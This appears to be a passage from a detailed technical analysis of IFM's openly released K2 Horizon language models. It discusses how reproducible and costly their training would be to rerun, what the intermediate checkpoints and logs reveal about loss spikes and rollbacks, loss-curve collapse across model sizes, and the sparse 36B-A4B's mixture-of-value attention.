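RL makes a replay even harder. For tasks that involve tools, IFM's system generated attempts on one group of machines while another group updated the weights. It added each attempt to a batch when the attempt finished, so the contents of a batch depended on how fast each sandbox ran. New weights could also arrive partway through an attempt, so one version of the model wrote the beginning and another wrote the end. IFM discarded an attempt only if some of its text came from a version more than five updates old. To replay the training, an outsider would need a record of every attempt and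 of which version wrote each part.

Averaging checkpoints and merging the five RL versions are much easier to repeat, because these steps are calculations on finished weights. IFM also published the code for the merge. Anyone with the right input checkpoints could redo both steps and compare the results with IFM's, but the inputs may not all be public. IFM usually kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, which makes 220 for the 36B-A4B's pre-training alone, but it published only 69 across all of that model's stages.

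### Rerunning the recipe

Most of these obstacles don't affect a rerun, because it doesn't need the same batches or rounding errors. An outsider would still have to generate suitable data for the later stages.

The main teacher models that the K2 Team names (GPT-OSS-120B, several Qwen models, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) all have downloadable weights, so existing copies will keep working even if a developer stops offering a model. An outsider who plans to rerun the training should save copies now and note the exact version of each.

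Web services and online sources are less likely to stay available. Keenable, the search service that IFM used to find source material, is commercial, and owners can take down the GitHub projects and office documents behind many of the tasks. Similar data is still enough for a rerun if the model depends more on the data's general character than on particular documents. IFM's argument for diverse, largely unchecked data implies this, but nobody has shown it for the later stages.

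RL adds more dependencies. To train the flagship's search version, IFM used a local copy of Wikipedia, live web search from the company Serper and page reading from the company Jina. It cached the results of web requests, but the November inventory doesn't list the cache. A language model judged whether the answers were right. For the scientific-reasoning version, the K2 Team identifies the judge as GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, but its descriptions of the search and knowledge-work training don't name the judge. The choice of judge matters because a more lenient one would reward different behaviour. Some of the scientific-reasoning tasks came from commercial vendors, so an outsider would have to buy them, if they are still for sale, or find substitutes.

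The RL problems don't affect the 36B-A4B and the 32B, but their SFT data still has to come from the pipelines. "Complete recipe" is a fair description of their training settings but overstated for their data, and it is more overstated for the flagship.

It is unclear whether anyone outside IFM has attempted even a partial rerun of K2 Horizon. A finished rerun of one of the larger models would be surprising this soon, because IFM's full inventory dates only from 16 November. A rerun can succeed without the original data if that data is well described. In 2023, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu reproduced Meta's first LLaMA models as OpenLLaMA. Meta had described its training data but not published it, so they used RedPajama, a public dataset that others had assembled from Meta's description. With largely the same training settings, OpenLLaMA performed about as well as the originals on most of their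 tests. However, LLaMA's data was mostly ordinary web text, which is easier to replace than millions of agent trajectories.

EleutherAI's Pythia models are a closer precedent, because their data and code were fully public. *PolyPythias* (2025) retrained five small Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each. Most of the runs developed similarly, but a few became unstable. One bad rerun of K2 Horizon would therefore be weak evidence against IFM's recipe, because the cause might be an unlucky random seed. A fair test might need several runs, which are affordable at 410 million parameters but very expensive at 36 billion.

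### What a rerun would cost

A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Calculating the prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the gradients takes about four more.

IFM used NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table assumes that training achieves 40 percent of that speed and that an H200 costs three dollars an hour to rent. That price is a round number chosen for illustration, and the costs in the table are proportional to it.

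| Model | Operations in pre-training | H200 hours | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 19,000 | $56,000 |
| 3.7B | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 350,000 | $1.0 million |
| 36B-A4B | $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 430,000 | $1.3 million |
| 7B | $9.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 640,000 | $1.9 million |
| 375B-A23B | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 32B | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.0 million | $8.9 million |

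The 32B model took the most computation to pre-train, about twice as much as the flagship. It uses 32.2 billion parameters for every token, compared with the flagship's 23.6 billion, and it trained on 21.9 trillion tokens instead of 15.1 trillion.

The difference in rental cost may be smaller than the table suggests, because mixture-of-experts models usually use hardware less efficiently. GPUs must send tokens back and forth between experts, and each expert handles only a small share of the batch. If the flagship ran at 20 percent efficiency and the 32B model at 40 percent, they would cost about the same.

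The formula also omits the computation for the vocabulary's output table and for attention's comparisons between tokens. With 8k sequences, these add roughly a sixth to the total for the 32B and about half for the 36B-A4B. A more realistic cost for pre-training the 36B-A4B is therefore about two million dollars.

Mid-training and SFT add about a tenth to the 36B-A4B's token count but more than a tenth to its computation, because attention takes much more work in long documents. An outsider would also have to generate the missing data. Writing text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a teacher with 17 billion active parameters, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, would need about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations to write 1.17 trillion tokens, the size of IFM's collection for the later stages. That is less than a tenth of the 36B-A4B's pre-training computation, and public datasets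 and real code would supply part of the text. However, GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training, and agents have to reread long histories as they work.

None of these figures includes salaries, storage, failed runs or preliminary experiments. A rerun should need fewer experiments than the original because IFM has already chosen the settings, and avoiding those experiments is the largest financial saving from IFM's openness.

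By these estimates, a university group with a good grant could repeat the 0.9B's pre-training. It would take about 12 days on 64 H200s by the simple formula, and perhaps three weeks with the work the formula omits. The 36B-A4B is realistic for a national computing centre or a well-funded company. The 32B would take about four months on 1,024 GPUs by the same formula, so few organisations could spare the hardware to check IFM's description.

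### Checking single findings

Xing's claim is strongest for individual findings, because many of them take little compute to test and some require no training. Anyone can recalculate the K2 Team's statistics about loss and instability from the logs, or load a published checkpoint and look for a particular behaviour.

Outsiders could also afford to repeat IFM's small experiments. To choose the batch size, IFM did 54 training runs, combining three model widths, two batch sizes and nine learning rates. The 99 runs behind its choice of data mix used at most 1.5 billion parameters and 59 billion tokens each. By the simple formula, a run at both limits would take about 370 H200 hours and cost about 1,100 dollars. All 99 would cost at most 110,000 dollars, and in practice far less because most were much smaller. Repeating them would test IFM's fitted curves, but not its predictions for larger models.

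The intermediate checkpoints let researchers run tests on the full-size model without repeating the whole training run. For example, a researcher could test whether averaging late checkpoints works as well as lowering the learning rate. They could take a checkpoint of the 36B-A4B from near step 1,075,000, lower the learning rate over the next 25,000 steps and compare the result with IFM's average. By the simple formula, this would take about 9,800 H200 hours and cost about 29,000 dollars. Training the model from the beginning would cost more than 40 times as much.

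Benchmark scores vary in how repeatable they are. IFM ran the models with a setting that makes their answers partly random. On Apex-Agents, a test of professional tasks, the flagship scored 24.8 percent in a single run of 420 tasks. Chance could move that score by about two points in either direction. GLM-5.2 scored 26.9 and MiniMax M3 scored 23.8, so a second run could easily change the order.

Some of the tests also use closed models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded Apex-Agents, GPT-5.4 graded WildClawBench, and GPT-5.5 graded some of the small models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam. When Google or OpenAI retires one of these models, nobody outside the company can repeat the test exactly. Losing a judge model would therefore affect IFM's results more than losing a teacher model would affect its training data.

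Tests that a program can grade are a good starting point for an outsider who wants to check IFM's scores. IFM ran the 7B and 3.7B models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 1,055 programming problems, with four attempts per problem and automatic tests of the code. On AIME 2026 it used 32 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, a large gap between an outsider's score and IFM's would point to a different set-up or an error rather than chance.

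## What checkpoints and logs show about pre-training

Intermediate checkpoints and training logs can show when a model acquired an ability and what went wrong during training, which the finished model does not show directly. Researchers can test each checkpoint, look inside it for what changed, or continue training from it under different conditions. The logs cover the steps between checkpoints and may include failures that left no trace in the final weights.

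### What researchers learn from checkpoints

EleutherAI set the pattern for releasing intermediate checkpoints with its Pythia models in 2023. According to *Logic Before Language* (2026), suites such as Pythia and Ai2's OLMo have let researchers follow how abilities and internal structures develop during pre-training. They have found that models from different families, trained on different mixes of data, acquire skills in broadly similar ways.

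*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to study how in-context learning develops. This is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and the study found the order in which its parts appear. At the earliest checkpoint tested, both models could already copy a label that occurs twice in the prompt. The ability to refrain from copying when every label occurs only once came next, and the 1B model began to show it between 315 billion and 839 billion training tokens. Choosing a label by the class of the example came last. The 7B model could do this by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model never did. Pythia-1.4B scored at chance on the task at every checkpoint, so it could not be used to find the order. Public checkpoints of stronger models are therefore useful even though Pythia has more checkpoints.

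Researchers can also use checkpoints as starting points for further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360's Amber on the same datasets, then tested the results on the task they were fine-tuned for and on ten general benchmarks. It found that longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune. K2 Horizon would allow a much harsher test, because the 3.7B model was pre-trained on about 5,800 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the ratio for OLMo-2-7B.

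IFM also left some obvious measurements for others to make. It did not run its main benchmarks on the flagship during phase 1, the first 210,000 steps. It used different test procedures in pre-training and mid-training, so its curves have a break between the two. An outsider could run the same procedure on checkpoints from both stages.

### Spacing, loading and storage

IFM keeps a model's checkpoints as labelled versions of one Hugging Face repository. Users load a checkpoint by passing its label to the loading function as the `revision`. On the 7B's September model card, IFM listed `base_final` for the end of pre-training, a series of `mid_*_final` labels for the mid-training stages, and `main` for the default version. A user who forgets to set the revision gets `main`, which can easily make a comparison invalid.

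Each storage figure below is the number of checkpoints times the size of the final model. The last column is an estimate of the average gap between pre-training checkpoints, calculated by dividing each model's amount of pre-training by its total number of checkpoints. Some of those checkpoints come from later stages, so the true average gaps are wider.

| Model | Checkpoints | Storage for all of them | Average gap in pre-training, at least |
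| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 36 | 80 gigabytes | 140 billion tokens |
| 3.7B | 68 | 0.7 terabytes | 320 billion tokens |
| 7B | 70 | 1.3 terabytes | 310 billion tokens |
| 32B | 69 | 4.8 terabytes | 320 billion tokens |
| 36B-A4B | 69 | 5.2 terabytes | 320 billion tokens |
| 375B-A23B | 68 | About 50 terabytes | 220 billion tokens |

These gaps are too wide for studying the start of training. EleutherAI saved Pythia at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) took 11 of its 27 Pythia checkpoints from those first 512 steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model it studied, while the 3.7B would have three in that range if its checkpoints were evenly spaced.

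Even the denser checkpoint suites can miss a transition. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for an attention pattern that forms before a model can copy repeated sequences. In OLMo-2, the pattern was present after 1 billion tokens, but the model could not yet copy. By the 21-billion-token checkpoint, it could. The K2 Horizon flagship passed 21 billion tokens after about 630 steps, while IFM usually kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. K2 Horizon is better suited to studying slow changes over trillions of tokens, which Pythia can't show because its models trained on only about 0.3 trillion.

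All the checkpoints of the 0.9B model fit on a laptop. A script can download, test and delete the flagship's checkpoints one at a time, so nobody needs to store them all at once, but each is so large that even a simple test needs a server with about eight H200s. Studying small models takes far less computing power. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers dozens of checkpoints of 1B and 7B OLMo models, and its main experiments took about six hours on Apple hardware.

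### What counts as a loss spike

Training loss falls slowly and with constant small fluctuations. A loss spike is a jump well outside them. To count spikes in the same way for every model, the K2 Team uses a score from its earlier work on K2-V2:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1 percent of the run. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and $m_t$. The factor 1.4826 puts $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ on the same scale as a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. An episode begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ stays below 2 for three steps in a row.

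In one example from phase 1 of the flagship's training, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training then continued as before. $z_t$ was about 15 at that step, so the typical fluctuation was about $0.18/15 = 0.012$, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

IFM's loss monitor used a cruder rule. It acted only if the loss stayed above 0.97 for 10 consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once, so it would have ignored this spike. In phase 2, the new data mix raised the ordinary loss to around 1.0, which would have met the first condition almost all the time. IFM presumably adjusted the thresholds for that phase, but the K2 Team gives only one set.

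### Spikes and rollbacks in the six models

After a failure, IFM resumed training from a saved checkpoint and abandoned the steps that followed it, which form a discarded branch. The K2 Team calls this a rollback if it rewound the run by more than 250 steps, the normal interval between checkpoints, and a restart otherwise. The team counted spikes on both the discarded branches and the final trajectory, the steps that led to the published model.

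| Model | Episodes, final trajectory | Episodes, discarded branches | Discarded share | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
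| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

The flagship was the least stable model, with about 127 episodes per 100,000 steps in phase 1, compared with 46 for the 7B and 3 for the 36B-A4B. Half of the phase-1 episodes on the final trajectory lasted four steps or fewer, but the worst reached a score of about 950.

The score measures each jump in loss relative to the model's own noise, so a jump of the same size scores higher in a model with a steadier loss. This makes the counts an imperfect measure of danger. The number of rollbacks is a useful second measure, and the flagship and the 7B stand out on it too.

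The 7B's trouble is hard to blame on bad data, because the 32B saw the same batches in the same order and had about a fifth as many episodes. Earlier evidence from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM supports this. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that PaLM had about 20 spikes, which its developers handled by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had set off the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that the spikes did not return when the developers fed the same batches to other checkpoints. It distinguishes the immediate trigger of a spike from the underlying instability that makes the model vulnerable to it.

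Outsiders can use K2 Horizon's logs to check whether the 7B and 32B models spike at the same steps. If many spikes coincide, particular batches probably trigger them. If few do, the state of each model matters more.

### The episode near step 199,500

Late in phase 1, near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. After restarts from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again at that step. One of these attempts stopped about five steps after the loss began to rise, which is too soon for the monitor's 10-step rule, so an engineer or some other safeguard probably stopped it.

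IFM then went back much further, to step 196,000, and repeated about 3,500 steps, or some 120 billion tokens. This time the run passed the same point without a loss spike. Four later resumes at step 199,500 also passed it without a spike, probably because they used a new checkpoint saved during the repeated run. If IFM trained on the same batches again, as it seems to have done, the weights or optimizer states in the old checkpoint were already bad before the loss spiked.

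The spikes returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. IFM resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only by going back to step 200,000. The monitor has no limit on how often it can resume from the same checkpoint. The K2 Team says this is deliberate, because repeated failures show an engineer that the checkpoint itself needs attention. An alert after the fifth failure would have given the engineer the same information with less waste.

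These repeats also inflate the phase-1 figures, because a spike counts again each time training repeats the same steps. If each restart from step 200,500 followed a new spike, this stretch accounts for about a quarter of the 184 episodes on discarded branches. Without it, the share of phase-1 spikes on discarded branches would fall from 69 to about 63 percent.

### Are the discarded branches public?

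The final trajectory shows almost none of this. Its curve has no jump at step 199,538 because it includes only the successful attempt. It also omits an excursion at step 84,114, where the loss rose to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. IFM went back to about step 82,000, and the replacement steps look normal. On the final trajectory alone, phase 1 of the flagship had about 40 episodes per 100,000 steps and the 7B had 37, so they seem equally stable. With the discarded branches included, the flagship's rate is almost three times the 7B's.

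IFM must have kept logs of the discarded branches, since the K2 Team counted the spikes in them, but the team does not say whether the public logs include those branches. It lists only eight logged runs for the flagship, far fewer than the number of restarts, so the failed attempts are either inside those eight logs or missing. They are included if the phase-1 log contains several losses for step 199,540, and missing if it does not. Checking this requires the exported data, because the charts on Weights & Biases show only a sample of the points in a long run and can skip a spike that lasts a few steps.

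The weights from the failed attempts would be even more useful. LLM360, a project associated with IFM, published checkpoints from two loss spikes in its earlier 65-billion-parameter model. *K2 Spike 1* contains ten checkpoints, numbered 160 to 178, and *K2 Loss Spike 2* pairs each checkpoint from the second spike with a normal one. K2 Horizon's inventory lists no such collection.

The missing optimizer states also make the loss spikes harder to explain. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces spikes to the optimizer's running average of squared gradients. When this average shrinks too far, the updates become too large and the loss jumps. In small language models, making the average respond faster to new gradients reduced the number of spikes. IFM used a fast setting, a decay rate of 0.95 per step instead of the default 0.999, but the flagship's loss still spiked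 often. Without the optimizer state from the checkpoint near step 199,500, researchers can't tell whether this happened there.

### Does a constant learning rate make spikes persist?

In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, and they were most frequent in the first 20 percent, according to MBZUAI's report on that model. K2 Horizon's spikes continued much later. The K2 Team suspects the learning rate is the reason. K2-V2's rate fell along a cosine curve from the start, while all the K2 Horizon models except the 0.9B stayed at their peak rate throughout pre-training. The 0.9B's rate also fell, and 91 percent of its spike episodes came early.

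If spikes were spread evenly, 40 percent would fall in the first 40 percent of a run. The 7B and 3.7B come close to that. The 36B-A4B's 67 percent is less informative because it is based on only 33 episodes. The flagship's figures depend on how episodes are counted. Leaving out the repeats near step 200,000 would raise phase 1's early share from 49 to about 59 percent. If the two phases count as a single run, 71 percent of the episodes fall in phase 1, which made up 47 percent of the steps.

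The 0.9B model is only weak evidence that the learning rate drives the spikes. A cosine schedule falls slowly at first, so the model's learning rate was still about 69 percent of its peak 40 percent of the way through the run. After that point, spikes became about 15 times rarer per step, although the average learning rate was only about 64 percent lower than before. The learning rate could explain such a large change if training becomes unstable abruptly once updates exceed some critical size, a mechanism that *COPUS* describes for changes in batch size. But early training may also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the schedule. The 0.9B model also differs from the other models in vocabulary, data and weight decay.

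Some other evidence favours IFM's explanation. The flagship had only two episodes in the first stage of mid-training, while its learning rate fell to a tenth of the peak. If episodes had been as frequent as in phase 2, the final trajectory would have had about ten. However, the data also changed, and this stage started from averaged weights. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) found that a much lower learning rate prevented spikes in a chemistry model but slowed training and raised the final loss. *MiniLingua* (2025), however, describes a small European model that trained for long stretches at constant learning rates and recovered from its gradient spikes without intervention.

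Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, may also explain late spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes slow "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after prolonged training, so very long runs might spike late whatever their schedule.

IFM's hypothesis is plausible, but IFM never trained the same model under both schedules. An outsider could do so with the 7B by taking a checkpoint from about 40 percent of the way through training and continuing one copy at the constant rate and another at a falling rate, both on the same text. At the 7B's usual frequency, 25,000 steps at the constant rate should produce about 11 episodes. Each copy would cost about 44,000 dollars under the earlier assumptions about speed and price. Several repeats would be better, because spikes come in clusters.

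### Gradient size gives almost no warning

A monitor would be far more useful if it could act before a spike, and gradient size is an obvious signal to try. The K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step of the flagship's training, accounting for other recent spikes and restarts.

Only gradients from the last ten steps before a spike clearly helped predict it. In phase 1, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient's size made the odds 1.9 times as high. The figure for phase 2 was almost the same, at 1.8. Gradients from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The team points out that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it.

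The finding is even more discouraging in practice. In phase 1 a spike began about once in 800 steps, so doubling the odds raises them to only about one in 400. A monitor that reacted to every such rise would nearly always raise a false alarm. IFM's monitor also ran only every 30 minutes, so it could not have used a warning that came ten steps before a spike.

This result concerns the gradient of the whole model, which can mask a problem in a single layer. The chemistry researchers diagnosed their instabilities by examining individual weight matrices. Others can do the same with K2 Horizon's published checkpoints, although the nearest one may be thousands of steps from a spike.

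### The unexplained drop in the 3.7B

A model's benchmark scores can fall sharply during training without a spike in the loss. About 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro fell by about 28 percentage points and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15. The K2 Team found no corresponding loss spike. By the next test, both scores were higher than before the drop. The flagship model had similar but milder dips near the end of mid-training on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MBPP, a programming test.

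The 3.7B's drop is too large to be chance, since MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and random variation is around half a point. Damage from a large spike also seems unlikely, because the 3.7B was among the most stable models in pre-training, with a single rollback. Large spikes are known to cause such drops, and *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that long-lasting spikes can bring benchmark scores close to random levels.

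The test may have been faulty, for instance because of a damaged copy of the checkpoint or a wrong setting. The model may also have given correct answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. Such a change in format would barely affect the training loss, which averages over millions of tokens, because only a few of them mark the final answer. A temporary loss of ability is also possible, since the learning rate was still almost 70 percent of its peak and the weights were therefore changing a good deal from step to step.

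Outsiders could narrow this down cheaply, because a 3.7B checkpoint takes up only 10 gigabytes:

1. Look up the full log around the drop. The K2 Team's chart shows the loss only at the tested checkpoints, so a short spike between them would not appear.
2. Load the affected checkpoint, if it is among the 68 published, and repeat both tests with IFM's own software. A normal score would point to a fault in the original test.
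3. If the score is still low, read the answers to see whether they are wrong, cut off or in an unusual format.
4. Measure the probability that the model gives to each answer option directly, without having it write a solution. If the right options still come out ahead, the knowledge survived.
5. Replace one layer at a time with the same layer from a neighbouring checkpoint and repeat the test. A sudden recovery would locate the fault.

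The logs for the other models also include regular benchmark scores. If scores for the 7B or 32B model also dipped at the same point in mid-training, the data would be the most likely cause.

Until someone explains the drop, researchers who use these checkpoints to find when an ability appears should also test the ones next to them. Anyone who had tested the 3.7B model only at the checkpoint with the drop would have concluded that mid-training was destroying its knowledge.

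## Comparing models trained on the same data

Researchers can rarely learn what a model's size or architecture contributes by comparing it with other published models, because most differ in too many other ways. For example, IFM wrote on the 36B-A4B's card that the model outscores dense models of about 30 billion parameters. It beats Google's Gemma 4 31B on five of the nine tests listed there. But Google trained Gemma on different text, so researchers can't tell whether the higher scores come from IFM's architecture or its data.

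Models from a single developer can be just as hard to compare. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not tell from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 papers whether the smaller models had trained on the flagship models' full datasets. Some small models also learn from a larger model's outputs, which helps them for reasons unrelated to their size.

Even with perfect records, a developer has to choose what to keep equal across model sizes. If all sizes train on the same text, the small models get far more text per parameter. Increasing the amount of text with model size avoids this, but the large models then learn from text that the small ones were not trained on. IFM chose the first option, while Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras chose the second for their Celerity family.

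### What the four models share

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models trained on the same corpus of 21.9 trillion tokens, with the same data mix, vocabulary, batch size, number of steps and weight decay. The 3.7B and the 36B-A4B also trained on identical batches at every step, and so did the 7B and the 32B. These two data orders are labeled A and B in the table.

| | 3.7B | 36B-A4B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
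| Data order | A | A | B | B |
| Layers | 36 | 48 | 36 | 64 |
| Width (numbers representing each token) | 2,560 | 2,560 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Peak learning rate | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 5,800 | 4,700 | 3,200 | 680 |

Both models in a pair train on the same batches at the same steps, so a batch of flawed or unusually difficult text can't explain a difference between them. However, IFM trained each model only once, and nobody knows how much the results would vary with another random start.

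The four models' training also differs after mid-training, because only the 3.7B and 7B went through reinforcement learning. Comparisons across all four are therefore cleanest before post-training.

### Why the loss curves nearly coincide

Larger models reach lower losses, so their raw loss curves lie at different heights. The K2 Team put the four curves on a common scale:

1. It left out the 3,000 warm-up steps and expressed each later step as a fraction $x$ of the remaining run.
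2. It took each model's median loss over the last 1 percent of steps, $L_{\text{end}}$.
3. It divided every loss by that median:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x)}{L_{\text{end}}}.$$

Suppose a small model's loss falls from 1.10 to 1.00 and a large model's from 0.88 to 0.80. On the new scale, both fall from 1.10 to 1.00. When the K2 Team plotted the losses of its four models on this scale, the curves were nearly the same.

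Researchers call this agreement "collapse". Qiu and colleagues (2025) first reported it in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, for small models on tasks such as predicting chess moves. Before dividing, they subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training can remove. Bergsma and colleagues found that dividing without this subtraction worked better for language models, and obtained collapse in models of up to 3.9 billion parameters.

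They also found that three things must match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the AdamW timescale. The timescale measures how long an update affects the weights before weight decay wears it away, as a fraction of the run:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta \lambda T},$$

where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $T$ the number of steps. For the 3.7B, $\tau$ is 0.038, or about 42,000 steps. For the 32B it is 0.10, or about 111,000 steps.

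The K2 Horizon models meet only the first condition. Their tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 8.5 and their timescales by a factor of 2.7. IFM deliberately gave a longer timescale to models with fewer tokens per parameter, following Cerebras's advice for tuning each model well. But the curves would have the same shape only if both values were equal across models. Based on the Cerebras results, the 3.7B's curve should drop earlier and flatten sooner than the 32B's.

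A standard formula for the loss helps to explain why the curves agree anyway. For a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens, it is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real runs. At a constant learning rate, the formula roughly describes every point of a run, with $D$ as the tokens so far. The four K2 Horizon models have the same $D$ at every step, so the last term, the only one that changes during training, is the same for all of them. Their normalized curves can then differ only because they divide by different final losses.

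That difference is tiny late in training. If two models' losses each fall by 0.03 in the second half of training, to 1.00 and 0.85, their normalized losses at the halfway point are 1.030 and 1.035. A gap of half a percent would be hard to see in the K2 Team's unsmoothed plot. For comparison, the flagship's loss typically fluctuated by more than 1 percent from step to step.

The K2 Team correctly notes that the normalization forces only the endpoints to agree. But the shared data and very long training would produce much of the remaining agreement even if the settings were somewhat off. The result is therefore weak evidence that IFM chose the best settings for each size, but better evidence that nothing went badly wrong, since a model with a lasting fault would diverge from the others.

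Bergsma and colleagues used collapse to find such a fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Its raw loss rose visibly only after 90 percent of training. They compared its curve with a smaller model's and found that the trouble began at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss.

The K2 Team calls its result a production-scale test of this approach. The result extends the evidence to much larger models and much longer training than the Cerebras experiments, which stopped at 1,280 tokens per parameter. The test is not fully independent of those experiments, because Joel Hestness worked on both projects. Outsiders could run a sharper test with the logs alone by smoothing the normalized curves of the 7B and 32B and subtracting one from the other. The two models trained on the same batches,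 so much of the noise should cancel. Under the theory, the 32B's curve should be slightly higher early in training.

### Mixture-of-value attention

The 36B-A4B has an unusual form of attention. In ordinary attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much information the model takes from the earlier token, and the value is that information. A layer computes every token's value with the same matrix, $v = xW$, where $x$ is the layer's representation of the token.

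Mixture-of-value attention (MoVA) gives the layer 64 such matrices. A router picks four of them for each token and combines their results:

$$v = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen four}} p_i \,\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_i).$$

The router also sets the weights $p_i$. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Without it, the four matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix that differs for each token.

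The model stores only the combined value, so MoVA needs no extra memory for long documents, but it makes the model larger. Based on the published dimensions, the value matrices hold about 7.5 billion parameters, a fifth of the model's total. The model uses about 0.5 billion of those 7.5 billion for each token.

IFM also added a softplus gate, which multiplies each number in the attention output by a positive factor. The factor starts near 1, so training begins with almost ordinary attention. The gate can shrink or amplify the output, whereas the sigmoid gate that many other models use can only shrink it.

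### How close the sparse model comes

The K2 Team writes that the 36B-A4B nearly matches the dense 32B with one-seventh of the active parameters. These are the scores at the end of mid-training:

| Test | 3.7B | 7B | 36B-A4B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 80.7 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
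| BBH | 84.4 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| MBPP | 86.4 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| IFEval (average) | 85.7 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 89.3 |

The sparse 36B-A4B is never more than 2.4 points behind the 32B and leads on three tests. This overstates how close the two models are, because the last four tests barely distinguish the 32B from the 7B, a model less than a quarter of its size. On the first four, the 36B-A4B closes about three quarters of the gap between the 7B and the 32B on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, somewhat more on MMLU-Pro, and nearly all of it on AIME. This is still impressive for a model with fewer active parameters than the 7B.

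The two models stay close after fine-tuning. The 32B leads on five of nine tests, the 36B-A4B on three, and they tie on Humanity's Last Exam. The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the 32B scores 62.6 and the 36B-A4B 58.6, a difference of fewer than four of the test's 89 tasks. The 36B-A4B's scores haven't changed since September, so it lost its early lead only because IFM finished the 32B.

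The figure of one-seventh also overstates the savings. With attention and the vocabulary's output table included, pre-training the 36B-A4B took closer to a fifth of the computation used for the 32B. The 36B-A4B also takes up slightly more memory.

### Testing the comparison

The K2 Team's list of settings gives the 36B-A4B a peak learning rate 2.7 times that of the 32B, although the team writes that the two models trained "on the same data with identical settings". Both rates follow IFM's rule for model size, and tuning each model separately is arguably fairer than forcing one rate on both. The difference still affects the raw loss curves, because pre-training ended at the peak rate and a higher rate leaves more random movement in the weights, which tends to raise the loss. The loss curve of the sparse 36B-A4B may therefore make it look slightly worse than it is.

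The models were also trained on the data in different orders. The order probably matters little over 22 trillion tokens, but IFM did not train any model in both orders, so the size of the effect is unknown. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the models' scores are therefore not meaningful.

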